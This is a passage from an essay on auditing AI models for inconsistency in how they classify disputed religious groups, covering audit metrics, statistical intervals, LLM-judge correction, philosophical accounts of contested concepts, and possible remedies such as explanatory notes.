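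*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of Swedish election issues, uses a simpler measure. It calls a model's tendency clear if at least half of its responses fall into one category. OpenAI's model had a clear tendency on 84 of 107 issues, but 77 of those tendencies were towards neutral or ambivalent text. This threshold is easy to report but, unlike the rates themselves, doesn't distinguish a model that includes Latter-day Saints in 51 of 100 runs from one that always includes them.

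Three more scores measure different kinds of mismatch. The direct answers and the indirect outputs come from separate conversations, so an auditor can't pair them one to one. The first two scores give the chance that a randomly chosen answer and a randomly chosen output conflict.

**Loss of neutrality** occurs when a model hedges in its direct answer but produces a one-sided output, meaning one that includes or excludes the group without mentioning the dispute:

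loss of neutrality = share of hedged answers × share of one-sided outputs

**Contradiction** occurs when a model gives a verdict and then acts on the opposite one:

contradiction = (share of "yes" × share of exclusions) + (share of "no" × share of inclusions)

**Task disagreement** leaves the direct answers out and compares the indirect tasks with one another:

task disagreement = highest inclusion ratio − lowest inclusion ratio

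An auditor should report these separately, because some mismatches are more severe than others.

### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. They show one model's results in English with search turned off, with 100 runs for each group.

| Request | Latter-day Saints | Presbyterians |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | 90 hedged, 8 yes, 2 no | 100 yes |
| One-word question | 85 yes, 15 no | 100 yes |
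| Hymn book label | 30 Christianity, 70 other | 100 Christianity |
| Count | 95 included (15 with a note about the dispute), 5 excluded | 100 included |
| List of ten | 40 named, 60 absent | 84 named, 16 absent |

All of the labels are one-sided because a single word has no room for a caveat, so the loss of neutrality for labels is 0.90 × 1.00 = 0.90. Fifteen of the counts mention the dispute, so the loss for counts is 0.90 × 0.85, or about 0.77.

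The contradiction score depends heavily on which direct question the auditor asks. With the open question, the score for labels is (0.08 × 0.70) + (0.02 × 0.30), or about 0.06. With the one-word question, it is (0.85 × 0.70) + (0.15 × 0.30) = 0.64. An audit should publish both scores, because a critic could accurately report that the model contradicts itself 64% of the time while its developer accurately put the figure at 6%.

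Some of the 0.64 is also due to randomness. Two runs of the one-word question would give different answers 25.5% of the time (2 × 0.85 × 0.15), and two runs of the labeling request would give different labels 42% of the time. These rates average about 34%, so this model's answers conflict with its labels nearly twice as often as its responses to the same request conflict with each other.

The inclusion ratios are 0.30 for labels, 0.95 for counts and 0.48 for lists. Task disagreement is 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65. This model nearly always counts Latter-day Saints as Christians in a table but usually labels their hymn book as belonging to another religion.

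#### How precise are 100 runs?

Latter-day Saints appeared in 40 of 100 lists, but another 100 runs might give 35 or 46. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that contains the true rate 95% of the time. The usual formula for this range is unreliable for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 questions and found that the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The formula is least reliable when the rate is close to 0% or 100%. If a group appeared in none of 100 lists, the formula would give a range from 0% to 0%, as if the group could never appear.

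Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval as one alternative. With *p* as the observed rate, *n* as the number of runs and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 40 lists out of 100, this gives 31% to 50%. For none out of 100, it gives 0% to 3.7%.

Both ranges assume the runs are independent, which is doubtful when they come from ten wordings. Suppose four wordings always produced a list with Latter-day Saints and the other six never did. The total would still be 40 out of 100, but the auditor would effectively have ten observations, one per wording. The Wilson interval for four out of ten is 17% to 69%. Reporting results for each wording would reveal the problem, and using more wordings with fewer runs each would reduce it.

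#### What the control group changes

A reader who saw only the 60 missing entries might conclude that the model usually classifies Latter-day Saints as non-Christian. How plausible that is depends on the result for Presbyterians, the control group.

| Invented result | Presbyterians in 84 lists | Presbyterians in 44 lists |
|---|---|---|
| Latter-day Saints | 40 lists | 40 lists |
| Inclusion ratio | 0.48 | 0.91 |
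| Gap between the groups | 44 points | 4 points |
| 95% interval for the gap | 31 to 55 points | −10 to 17 points |

If Presbyterians appeared in 84 lists, the model would be omitting Latter-day Saints far more often than an undisputed church of the same size. If Presbyterians appeared in only 44, the omissions would look like a result of limiting a list of American churches to ten names. The interval for the difference would then include zero, so the data would be compatible with no difference, but it would also include a gap of 17 points, so the data would not prove equal treatment.

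The intervals for the gap combine the two groups' Wilson intervals using Robert Newcombe's method, which assumes that the two rates come from separate batches of lists. Within one list, the churches share the same ten places, so naming one can leave no room for the other.

Even the 44-point gap wouldn't prove that the model was applying a doctrinal test. It might be leaving out Latter-day Saints because it names only the most familiar kinds of American church. That explanation would be less likely if Orthodox Christians, a smaller group, appeared in 80 lists, but it would remain plausible if they appeared in 38.

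### When another model does the scoring

Few auditors could read 14,400 outputs, so most would have a second model judge them. This judge will make mistakes, which may not cancel out. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a correction that uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity. In an audit of hedging, sensitivity would be the share of hedged answers that the judge marks as hedged, and specificity would be the share of other answers that it marks as not hedged.

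corrected rate = (judge's rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and labels 36% of a model's answers as hedged, the corrected rate is (0.36 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.10. The model hedged in only 10% of its answers, so the judge was wrong about most of the answers it labeled as hedged.

To measure sensitivity and specificity, people have to score some of the outputs by hand. For a judge with these error rates that reports 30%, Lee and colleagues calculate that it would take about 200 hand-scored examples to narrow the confidence interval to less than ten percentage points, even if the judge scored unlimited outputs. Many studies use far fewer. In *Quantifying Organizational Environmental Action from Web Data and Large Language Models* (2026), a model sorted religious congregations into ten denominational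 classes and matched a human reviewer on all 20 congregations checked, but the Wilson interval for 20 out of 20 goes down to 84%. With an average of two congregations per class, the check also provides little evidence of the model's accuracy for any particular denomination.

One set of hand-scored examples may not be enough for every model in the audit. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured judges with Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 and ranges from 0 for guessing to 1 for a perfect judge. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, it scored 0.38 on answers from one model and only 0.09 on answers from another. Applying the same correction to two models despite such differences can make the better one look worse, as happened in one of Fiedler's comparisons. In a milder case, the judge used by Israelsen and colleagues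 matched human raters almost perfectly on most models' conversion advice, but its scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro were off by an average of 0.8 points on a seven-point scale.

The judge's accuracy could also differ between tasks. The judge might recognise a hedge in a paragraph about Ahmadis but miss one in a footnote to a table, which would make the loss of neutrality look larger than it is. So the auditor should hand-score examples from each model and each task.

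Lee and colleagues assume that people agree on the right score or have a rule for settling disagreements, but people may disagree about how to score statements about religious membership. An evangelical might read "a restorationist church with roots in Christianity" as leaving Latter-day Saints out of Christianity, while a Latter-day Saint might read it as including them. Written scoring rules would help, and so would having people from both groups score the same examples. Where they still disagree, the auditor could report the results under both readings.

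When asked whether a table counts Latter-day Saints as Christians, the judge might also answer from general knowledge about who is a Christian instead of reading the table. It is safer to ask the judge to copy out the heading above "Latter-day Saints" and then have a simple program apply the scoring rules.

### Requests that supply their own criterion

If an auditor asks a model for "churches that accept the Nicene Creed", the wording already excludes Latter-day Saints, just as "everyone who identifies as Christian" includes them. The output then mainly shows that the model can follow instructions. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) makes this point about political writing tasks. When a user asks for a one-sided text, the model usually complies, so researchers learn little about any position of its own.

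Less obvious wording can have the same effect. The Taiwan benchmark includes "Please introduce Taiwan as a country", which assumes that Taiwan is one, and "Which country does Taiwan belong to?", which suggests that it isn't. Likewise, "mainstream Christian denominations" invites a narrower list than "Christian denominations". Before the test, an auditor could ask a few people from each side of the dispute to mark words that favour one answer in the requests and any labels.

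Requests that state a criterion are still useful as a separate test. If a model includes Latter-day Saints when told to use self-identification and excludes them when told to use the Nicene Creed, it can apply both criteria. Its answer to the neutral request then suggests which one it uses by default. If it gives the same answer under both criteria, it may be copying a fixed category from its sources.

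Web search makes the test harder to control, because the pages the model finds are based on different criteria for membership. The auditor should save those pages along with the answers, since a source such as Pakistan's census table could explain why a total number of Muslims leaves out Ahmadis.

### When the model changes during the audit

Companies update their models often, sometimes without changing the public name. If an auditor asked the direct questions in September and requested the lists in November, an apparent contradiction might come from a difference between two versions. Li and colleagues recorded the exact version of GPT-4 they tested, gpt-4-0314, which makes their results easier to interpret now.

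Auditors can often choose a fixed version of a model through a developer's programming interface, but most people use an app with its own instructions, memory and search. Companies have used this difference to dispute unfavourable results. When the British fact-checking charity Full Fact found errors in chatbots' answers, OpenAI replied that testing through a programming interface did not reproduce the typical ChatGPT experience. Google said the tests had used outdated Gemini models through an unrepresentative developer channel.

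An auditor could run the full set of requests through the programming interface and repeat a smaller set in the app. Sending the direct and indirect requests in random order would keep an update from affecting only one kind. The auditor could also run the same few requests at the beginning and end of the audit. If the model labelled the Latter-day Saint hymn book "Christianity" in 30 of 100 runs on the first day and 75 of 100 on the last, the company had probably changed something, and the combined results would not describe either version accurately.

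## Is a mismatch a fault, and what should a model do about it?

An audit might find that a model hedges when a user asks whether Latter-day Saints are Christians, but labels their hymn book "other" in 70 of 100 runs. The developer can't tell from that result alone whether to change anything. One person might see no conflict, because a label and a theological answer use different criteria. Another might object that a bare label misleads readers. Others would object only if the label overrode a religious community's right to define its members, or people's right to be called what they call themselves.

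### Can two different answers both be right?

Leaving a mismatch uncorrected is easiest to justify when the model is giving a count. Suppose a model hedges on whether Latter-day Saints are Christians and then gives Pew's figure for American Christians, which includes them. The hedge is about doctrine, but Pew counts people by what they call themselves. An evangelical who thinks Latter-day Saints are badly wrong about God can accept both the hedge and the figure, since nobody disputes that Latter-day Saints call themselves Christians.

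Definitions of religion itself have similar effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Religion*, the anthropologist Edward Tylor defined religion in 1871 as belief in spiritual beings, which leaves out forms of Buddhism without gods. The sociologist Emile Durkheim defined it by how it unites people into a moral community, and some scholars using such definitions count nationalism as a religion. *The Concept of Religion* notes that if religion means whatever holds a society together, every society has one by definition. The number of Christians likewise depends partly on what "Christian" means.

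The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) that some concepts inevitably involve endless disputes about their proper use. His examples were art, democracy, social justice and adherence to a religion, and he thought religion fitted best. He doubted that separating the meanings of such words would end the arguments about them.

Gallie imagined a championship in a game like skittles, with no scores and no judges. One team specialises in speed, another in direction, another in spin, and each team's supporters call their team "the champions" because they think it plays the game best. The team with the most and loudest supporters is the "effective" champion, but the other teams' supporters don't concede that it plays better.

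On Gallie's account, a concept works like this if people use it to praise an achievement, if they can rank the parts of that achievement differently, and if new circumstances can change what counts as achieving it. Each side must also know that others dispute its use of the word. To distinguish a real contest from a confusion between two ideas, Gallie added that all sides must accept the authority of the same original example, and that their rivalry must plausibly help keep its achievement alive.

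The argument over whether Latter-day Saints are Christians fits most of this. They and their evangelical critics both appeal to the first Christians, but Latter-day Saints stress that their church restores the original church, while the critics stress what they consider the essential truths of the gospel. Telling either side that the other uses "Christian" differently would probably not persuade them to give up the word.

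However, Gallie's first condition helps to defend the count. He wrote in a footnote that when people merely classify facts, it would be absurd to insist on one scheme over an equally good alternative without an evidential or methodological reason. Insisting makes sense when the word confers praise. "She led a Christian life" praises someone, but a number in a population table need not, so a demographer can count people by self-identification without praising them.

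This defence can excuse too much, because someone can think of a criterion afterwards for almost any output. A fair test is whether one criterion explains the whole table. If a model puts Latter-day Saints under "Christianity" and Jehovah's Witnesses under "other religions", the criterion can't be self-identification, since both call themselves Christians, or belief in the Trinity of the historic creeds, since both reject it.

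### What does a bare heading tell a reader?

Suppose a student asks for a table of religions in Pakistan, and the model correctly copies the 2023 census figures for Muslims and Ahmadis into separate rows. A student who has never heard of Ahmadis will probably conclude that they aren't Muslims, just as the separate row for Hindus means that Hindus aren't. The table gives only the Pakistani state's view. If the student had asked whether Ahmadis are Muslims, a hedged answer would have explained that Ahmadis consider themselves Muslims.

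Bowker and Star (1999) examine the consequences of classification in *Sorting Things Out*. In a passage reproduced in Dialogic's *Sorting Things Out* (2010), they argue that each category "valorizes some point of view and silences another". They say this is inescapable and not bad in itself, but that it is an ethical choice and therefore dangerous.

If they are right, the model can't produce a table that favours nobody. Moving Ahmadis into the Muslim row would favour the Ahmadis' own view over the state's. A critic can reasonably ask that readers at least be able to see that somebody made a choice and what it was.

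How much a mismatch matters depends on how people use the categories. *Sorting Things Out*, by Morville, quotes a line from Bowker and Star's book saying that classifications give people either "advantage" or "suffering". Bowker and Star's examples range from sorting laundry for machine or hand washing to apartheid South Africa's classification of people as European, Asian, coloured or black. A student's table is much closer to the laundry example, but a list of job applicants that labels some of them "Ahmadi" could be closer to the apartheid one. A model often can't determine how its output will be used.

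Readers may take a heading less seriously than this argument assumes. Many people know that where a library shelves a book doesn't decide who belongs to a religion. But in the dispute over Google's answers about the caliph, Ahmadis and their opponents both treated a search result as if it conferred standing. They already cared about the question, so their reaction doesn't show what an uninformed student would think. A survey could test that by showing people the table with and without a note, then asking whether Ahmadis consider themselves Muslims.

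### May a religious community decide who belongs to it?

Many Jews would object to a list of the branches of Judaism that included Messianic Judaism, even with a note. The main branches disagree about a great deal, but they all reject Messianic Judaism. A model that lists it beside Orthodox and Reform Judaism overrides nearly every Jewish organisation on a matter that those organisations consider basic to their identity.

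That is a serious reason to leave Messianic Jews off, or at least to say who disagrees. But it isn't obvious who can exercise a religion's right to define its members. The Catholic Church has officials who can rule on who is a Catholic. Judaism, Islam and Christianity as a whole have no such officials, just as Gallie's championship has no judges.

The argument is also circular. To find out whether the Jewish community accepts Messianic Jews, one must first decide whether Messianic Jews are part of that community and get a say. In practice they are too few to affect the result, but that creates another problem. If the larger part of a religion can always exclude the smaller part, a group's membership depends on its size.

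### Should people be called what they call themselves?

When a model goes by self-identification, nobody else has to decide who belongs to a religion. People usually know their own religion better than a stranger does, and they suffer most of the harm when others misname them. Self-identification can place a disputed group outside a religion as well as inside it. Many Druze, for example, don't call themselves Muslims, so a model that lists the Druze under "Islam" to be inclusive gives them a label they don't use.

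The seventeenth-century philosopher Edward Herbert made a similar mistake on a larger scale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Herbert wanted to remind warring Christians of what they had in common, and proposed that every religion worships one supreme deity. He knew that some peoples worshipped several gods or forces of nature. He counted them as religious only by attributing his own belief to them, arguing that they were really worshipping the supreme deity through those gods and forces.

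Self-identification also doesn't settle how to classify the Druze, because some of them place their faith within Islam and others don't. A model can follow one person's description of their own religion, but if a group's members disagree, any heading it chooses for the group will contradict how some of them describe themselves.

### Where the two claims collide

The clearest conflict is over whether Ahmadis are Muslims. Many Muslims feel that calling Ahmadis Muslims changes what their own religion means. Ahmadis say that they are Muslims and that nobody else can decide this for them. A table with one row for Islam and another for other religions cannot classify Ahmadis in a way that satisfies both sides.

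The two claims conflict less if each covers only what the people making it do themselves. A Sunni congregation can then decide who leads its prayers, and an Ahmadi can call himself a Muslim, but neither can control what a third party writes.

The UK Supreme Court made roughly this distinction in a 2009 case about JFS, a Jewish school in London. The school gave priority to children whom the Chief Rabbi's office recognised as Jewish, and had turned away a boy whose mother had converted in a non-Orthodox synagogue. A majority of the judges held that this was discrimination on ethnic grounds. The Chief Rabbi could still decide whom to recognise as Jewish for religious purposes, but the school couldn't allocate places on that basis.

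Pakistani law treats Ahmadis as non-Muslims, and an Ahmadi can go to prison for calling himself a Muslim. This is a reason to treat the two possible errors differently. A model that lists Ahmadis under Islam will offend many Muslims but leaves them free to disagree, while one that lists them under "other religions" without explanation repeats a definition that the authorities use to jail people. When exclusion carries penalties like these, self-identification is the safer rule for a list or a total.

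It's a worse rule for labelling individuals. If a user in Lahore asks a model to add a religion to each name on a staff list, labelling an Ahmadi employee "Ahmadi" could expose them to harassment, and labelling them "Muslim" could help document an offence. The model should leave the column blank.

Gallie hoped that people who recognised a concept as essentially contested would argue better, because they would see rival uses as permanently valuable criticism of their own. He also worried that people who gave up hope of converting their opponents might decide "to damn the heretics", but answered that "evil men always want quick victories" and would have acted without a philosopher's argument. Pakistan's 1974 amendment made Ahmadis non-Muslims in law, but they still called themselves Muslims.

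### Could a list of shared features settle the question?

Jonathan Z. Smith, a historian of religions, proposed classifying religions without looking for one feature that every member has. Vridar's *Did Jonathan Z. Smith Really Not Understand Ideal Types* (2020) quotes Smith's example of six individuals with different characteristics.

| Individual | Characteristics |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C, D |
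| 3 | A, B, D |
| 4 | A, C, D |
| 5 and 6 | F, G, H |

Any two of the first four individuals share two characteristics, so they resemble each other, but no characteristic belongs to all four. A rule such as "members must have A" would wrongly exclude individual 2. Smith called such a group polythetic. Individuals 5 and 6 form a conventional class because they share the same three characteristics.

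The scholar James Davila applied the idea to ancient Judaism. His list of common features, reproduced in PaleoJudaica's *Judaism or Judaisms* (2006), has seven items:

- worship of the God of Israel alone
- acceptance of certain books as Jewish scripture
- observance of Jewish customs and laws
- support for the Temple in Jerusalem
- self-identification with the Jewish nation
- membership in and acceptance by a Jewish community
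- acceptance of Palestine as the holy land

Self-identification and recognition by others are both on the list, and neither is decisive.

Davila wrote the list for antiquity, but someone could try applying it to Messianic Jews today. Without the Temple, which the Romans destroyed in 70 CE, six features remain. Messianic Jews typically have four of them: the scriptures, many of the customs, the self-identification and the attachment to the land. They would say they also worship only the God of Israel, but other Jews would say that worshipping Jesus breaks that rule. Whether a Jewish community accepts them depends on whether their own congregations count as Jewish communities. So they would have between four and six of the features, depending on who is judging.

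Davila allows for borderline cases that have some of the features but not enough, but the method doesn't specify how many are enough. People can therefore still disagree about which features to use and how many to require. The method is still useful to a model that can write a paragraph, because the model can report which features a group shares with the rest of a religion and which it doesn't. It's much less useful when the model has to put each group under one of two headings in a table.

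### Five remedies

One remedy is for the model to state its criterion. Under a list of American churches, it could write: "This list goes by what groups call themselves; some other churches do not regard Latter-day Saints as Christian." The list still includes Latter-day Saints, but readers now know why and that some Christians disagree.

The model needs the correct criterion, however, and may not have it if it copied the number from its training text. Adding "by self-identification" to Pew's world total for Jews would be wrong for nearly half of them, because the Israeli part of the total follows religious law. Inventing a criterion is worse than giving none, because it makes the number look better documented than it is.

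Citing the source is safer because readers can check it. But a reader who sees only "Pakistan's 2023 census" may not know that it separates Ahmadis from Muslims, so a good note for a count gives both the source and the relevant rule: "This total comes from Pakistan's 2023 census, which counts 162,684 Ahmadis separately from Muslims, in line with the constitution." It is harder for a model to cite a source for a list it has composed from memory.

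An "undetermined" label would let a model hedge when it sorts books or requests under fixed headings. It suits the Druze fairly well, because they disagree among themselves. The drawback for Latter-day Saints is that they are sure of their own religion but would be labeled "undetermined", while Catholics, whom some Protestants also reject, would not.

The label also complicates percentages, because an auditor who leaves "undetermined" books out of the total raises every other share. Pew Research Center similarly leaves out people who skip a census question on religion, which in effect assumes that they have the same mix of religions as everyone else. In England and Wales, 6% of the population skipped the question in 2021. If 47% of all residents had answered "Christian" (an invented figure), the share among those who answered would be 50%.

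Asking the user works well for big jobs. A librarian with a thousand books to label can say once where Latter-day Saint books should go, and the model can apply that answer to every similar case. For a student who wants a quick list, answering the question could take longer than the task itself, and a model running in an automated system may have no user to ask.

Google leaves even more to users of its AI Overviews. Its documentation warns that the summaries "can and will make mistakes" and suggests checking other sources and rephrasing the question, according to *Google’s AI Search Has Struggled With One Religious Question for Years*. Rephrasing does reveal the dispute over the caliph, but users who don't know about it have no reason to rephrase.

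The last remedy is for the developer to publish one default, such as self-identification, which the model follows unless the user asks for something else. An auditor could then treat any departure from the default as an ordinary error. The developer would also have to apply the default to groups it had never thought about, which makes quiet favouritism harder. The default still favours one view of membership, so a Baptist who thinks doctrine decides who belongs will get lists he considers wrong. He can ask for a list of churches that accept the Nicene Creed, but he has to know that the model won't use that test by default.

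A published default does little for readers who never see the developer's rules, so it works best with short notes. Self-identification is the most practical default, as it is for demographers. If data were gathered under another rule, as in Israel's register, the model would still have to use that rule and say so.

### What do the notes cost?

Naming the ten largest Christian groups in Pew's American survey takes 13 words. The suggested note about Latter-day Saints is 18 words long, so it would more than double the length of the answer. That is tolerable once, but a user who asked for ten such lists would have good reason to be annoyed by the tenth note, and might stop reading notes that matter more.

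Some notes aren't needed. A user who wants only the Muslim share of Pakistan's population doesn't need to hear about the dispute over Ahmadis, because the recorded number of Ahmadis is too small to change the rounded figure. Someone who asks for the world's largest religion doesn't need a note about Latter-day Saints, because Christianity would still be the largest without them. A sensible test for including a note is whether another widely used criterion would visibly change the output. Headings often need a note even when numbers don't, because a group has to go under one heading or another however small it is.

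Notes can also give a minor quarrel more attention than it deserves. Almost every church has somebody who denies that it is Christian. Taha Yasseri wants AI systems to make disagreement visible, but if a model noted every objection, the objections would take up most of a list of denominations, and a reader might conclude that Catholics' status as Christians is as widely disputed as that of Latter-day Saints. The model needs a threshold, such as a formal ruling by a state or a major religious body, or an objection held by a substantial share of the religion's members. Pew's 2007 poll suggests that the objection to Latter-day Saints would meet the threshold.

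That threshold should apply to outsiders' objections, not to a group's description of itself. Ahmadis are a tiny share of the people who call themselves Muslims, so a rule that dropped every minority opinion would drop theirs. The note under a table of Pakistan's religions would then explain why the state doesn't count them as Muslims without mentioning that they disagree.
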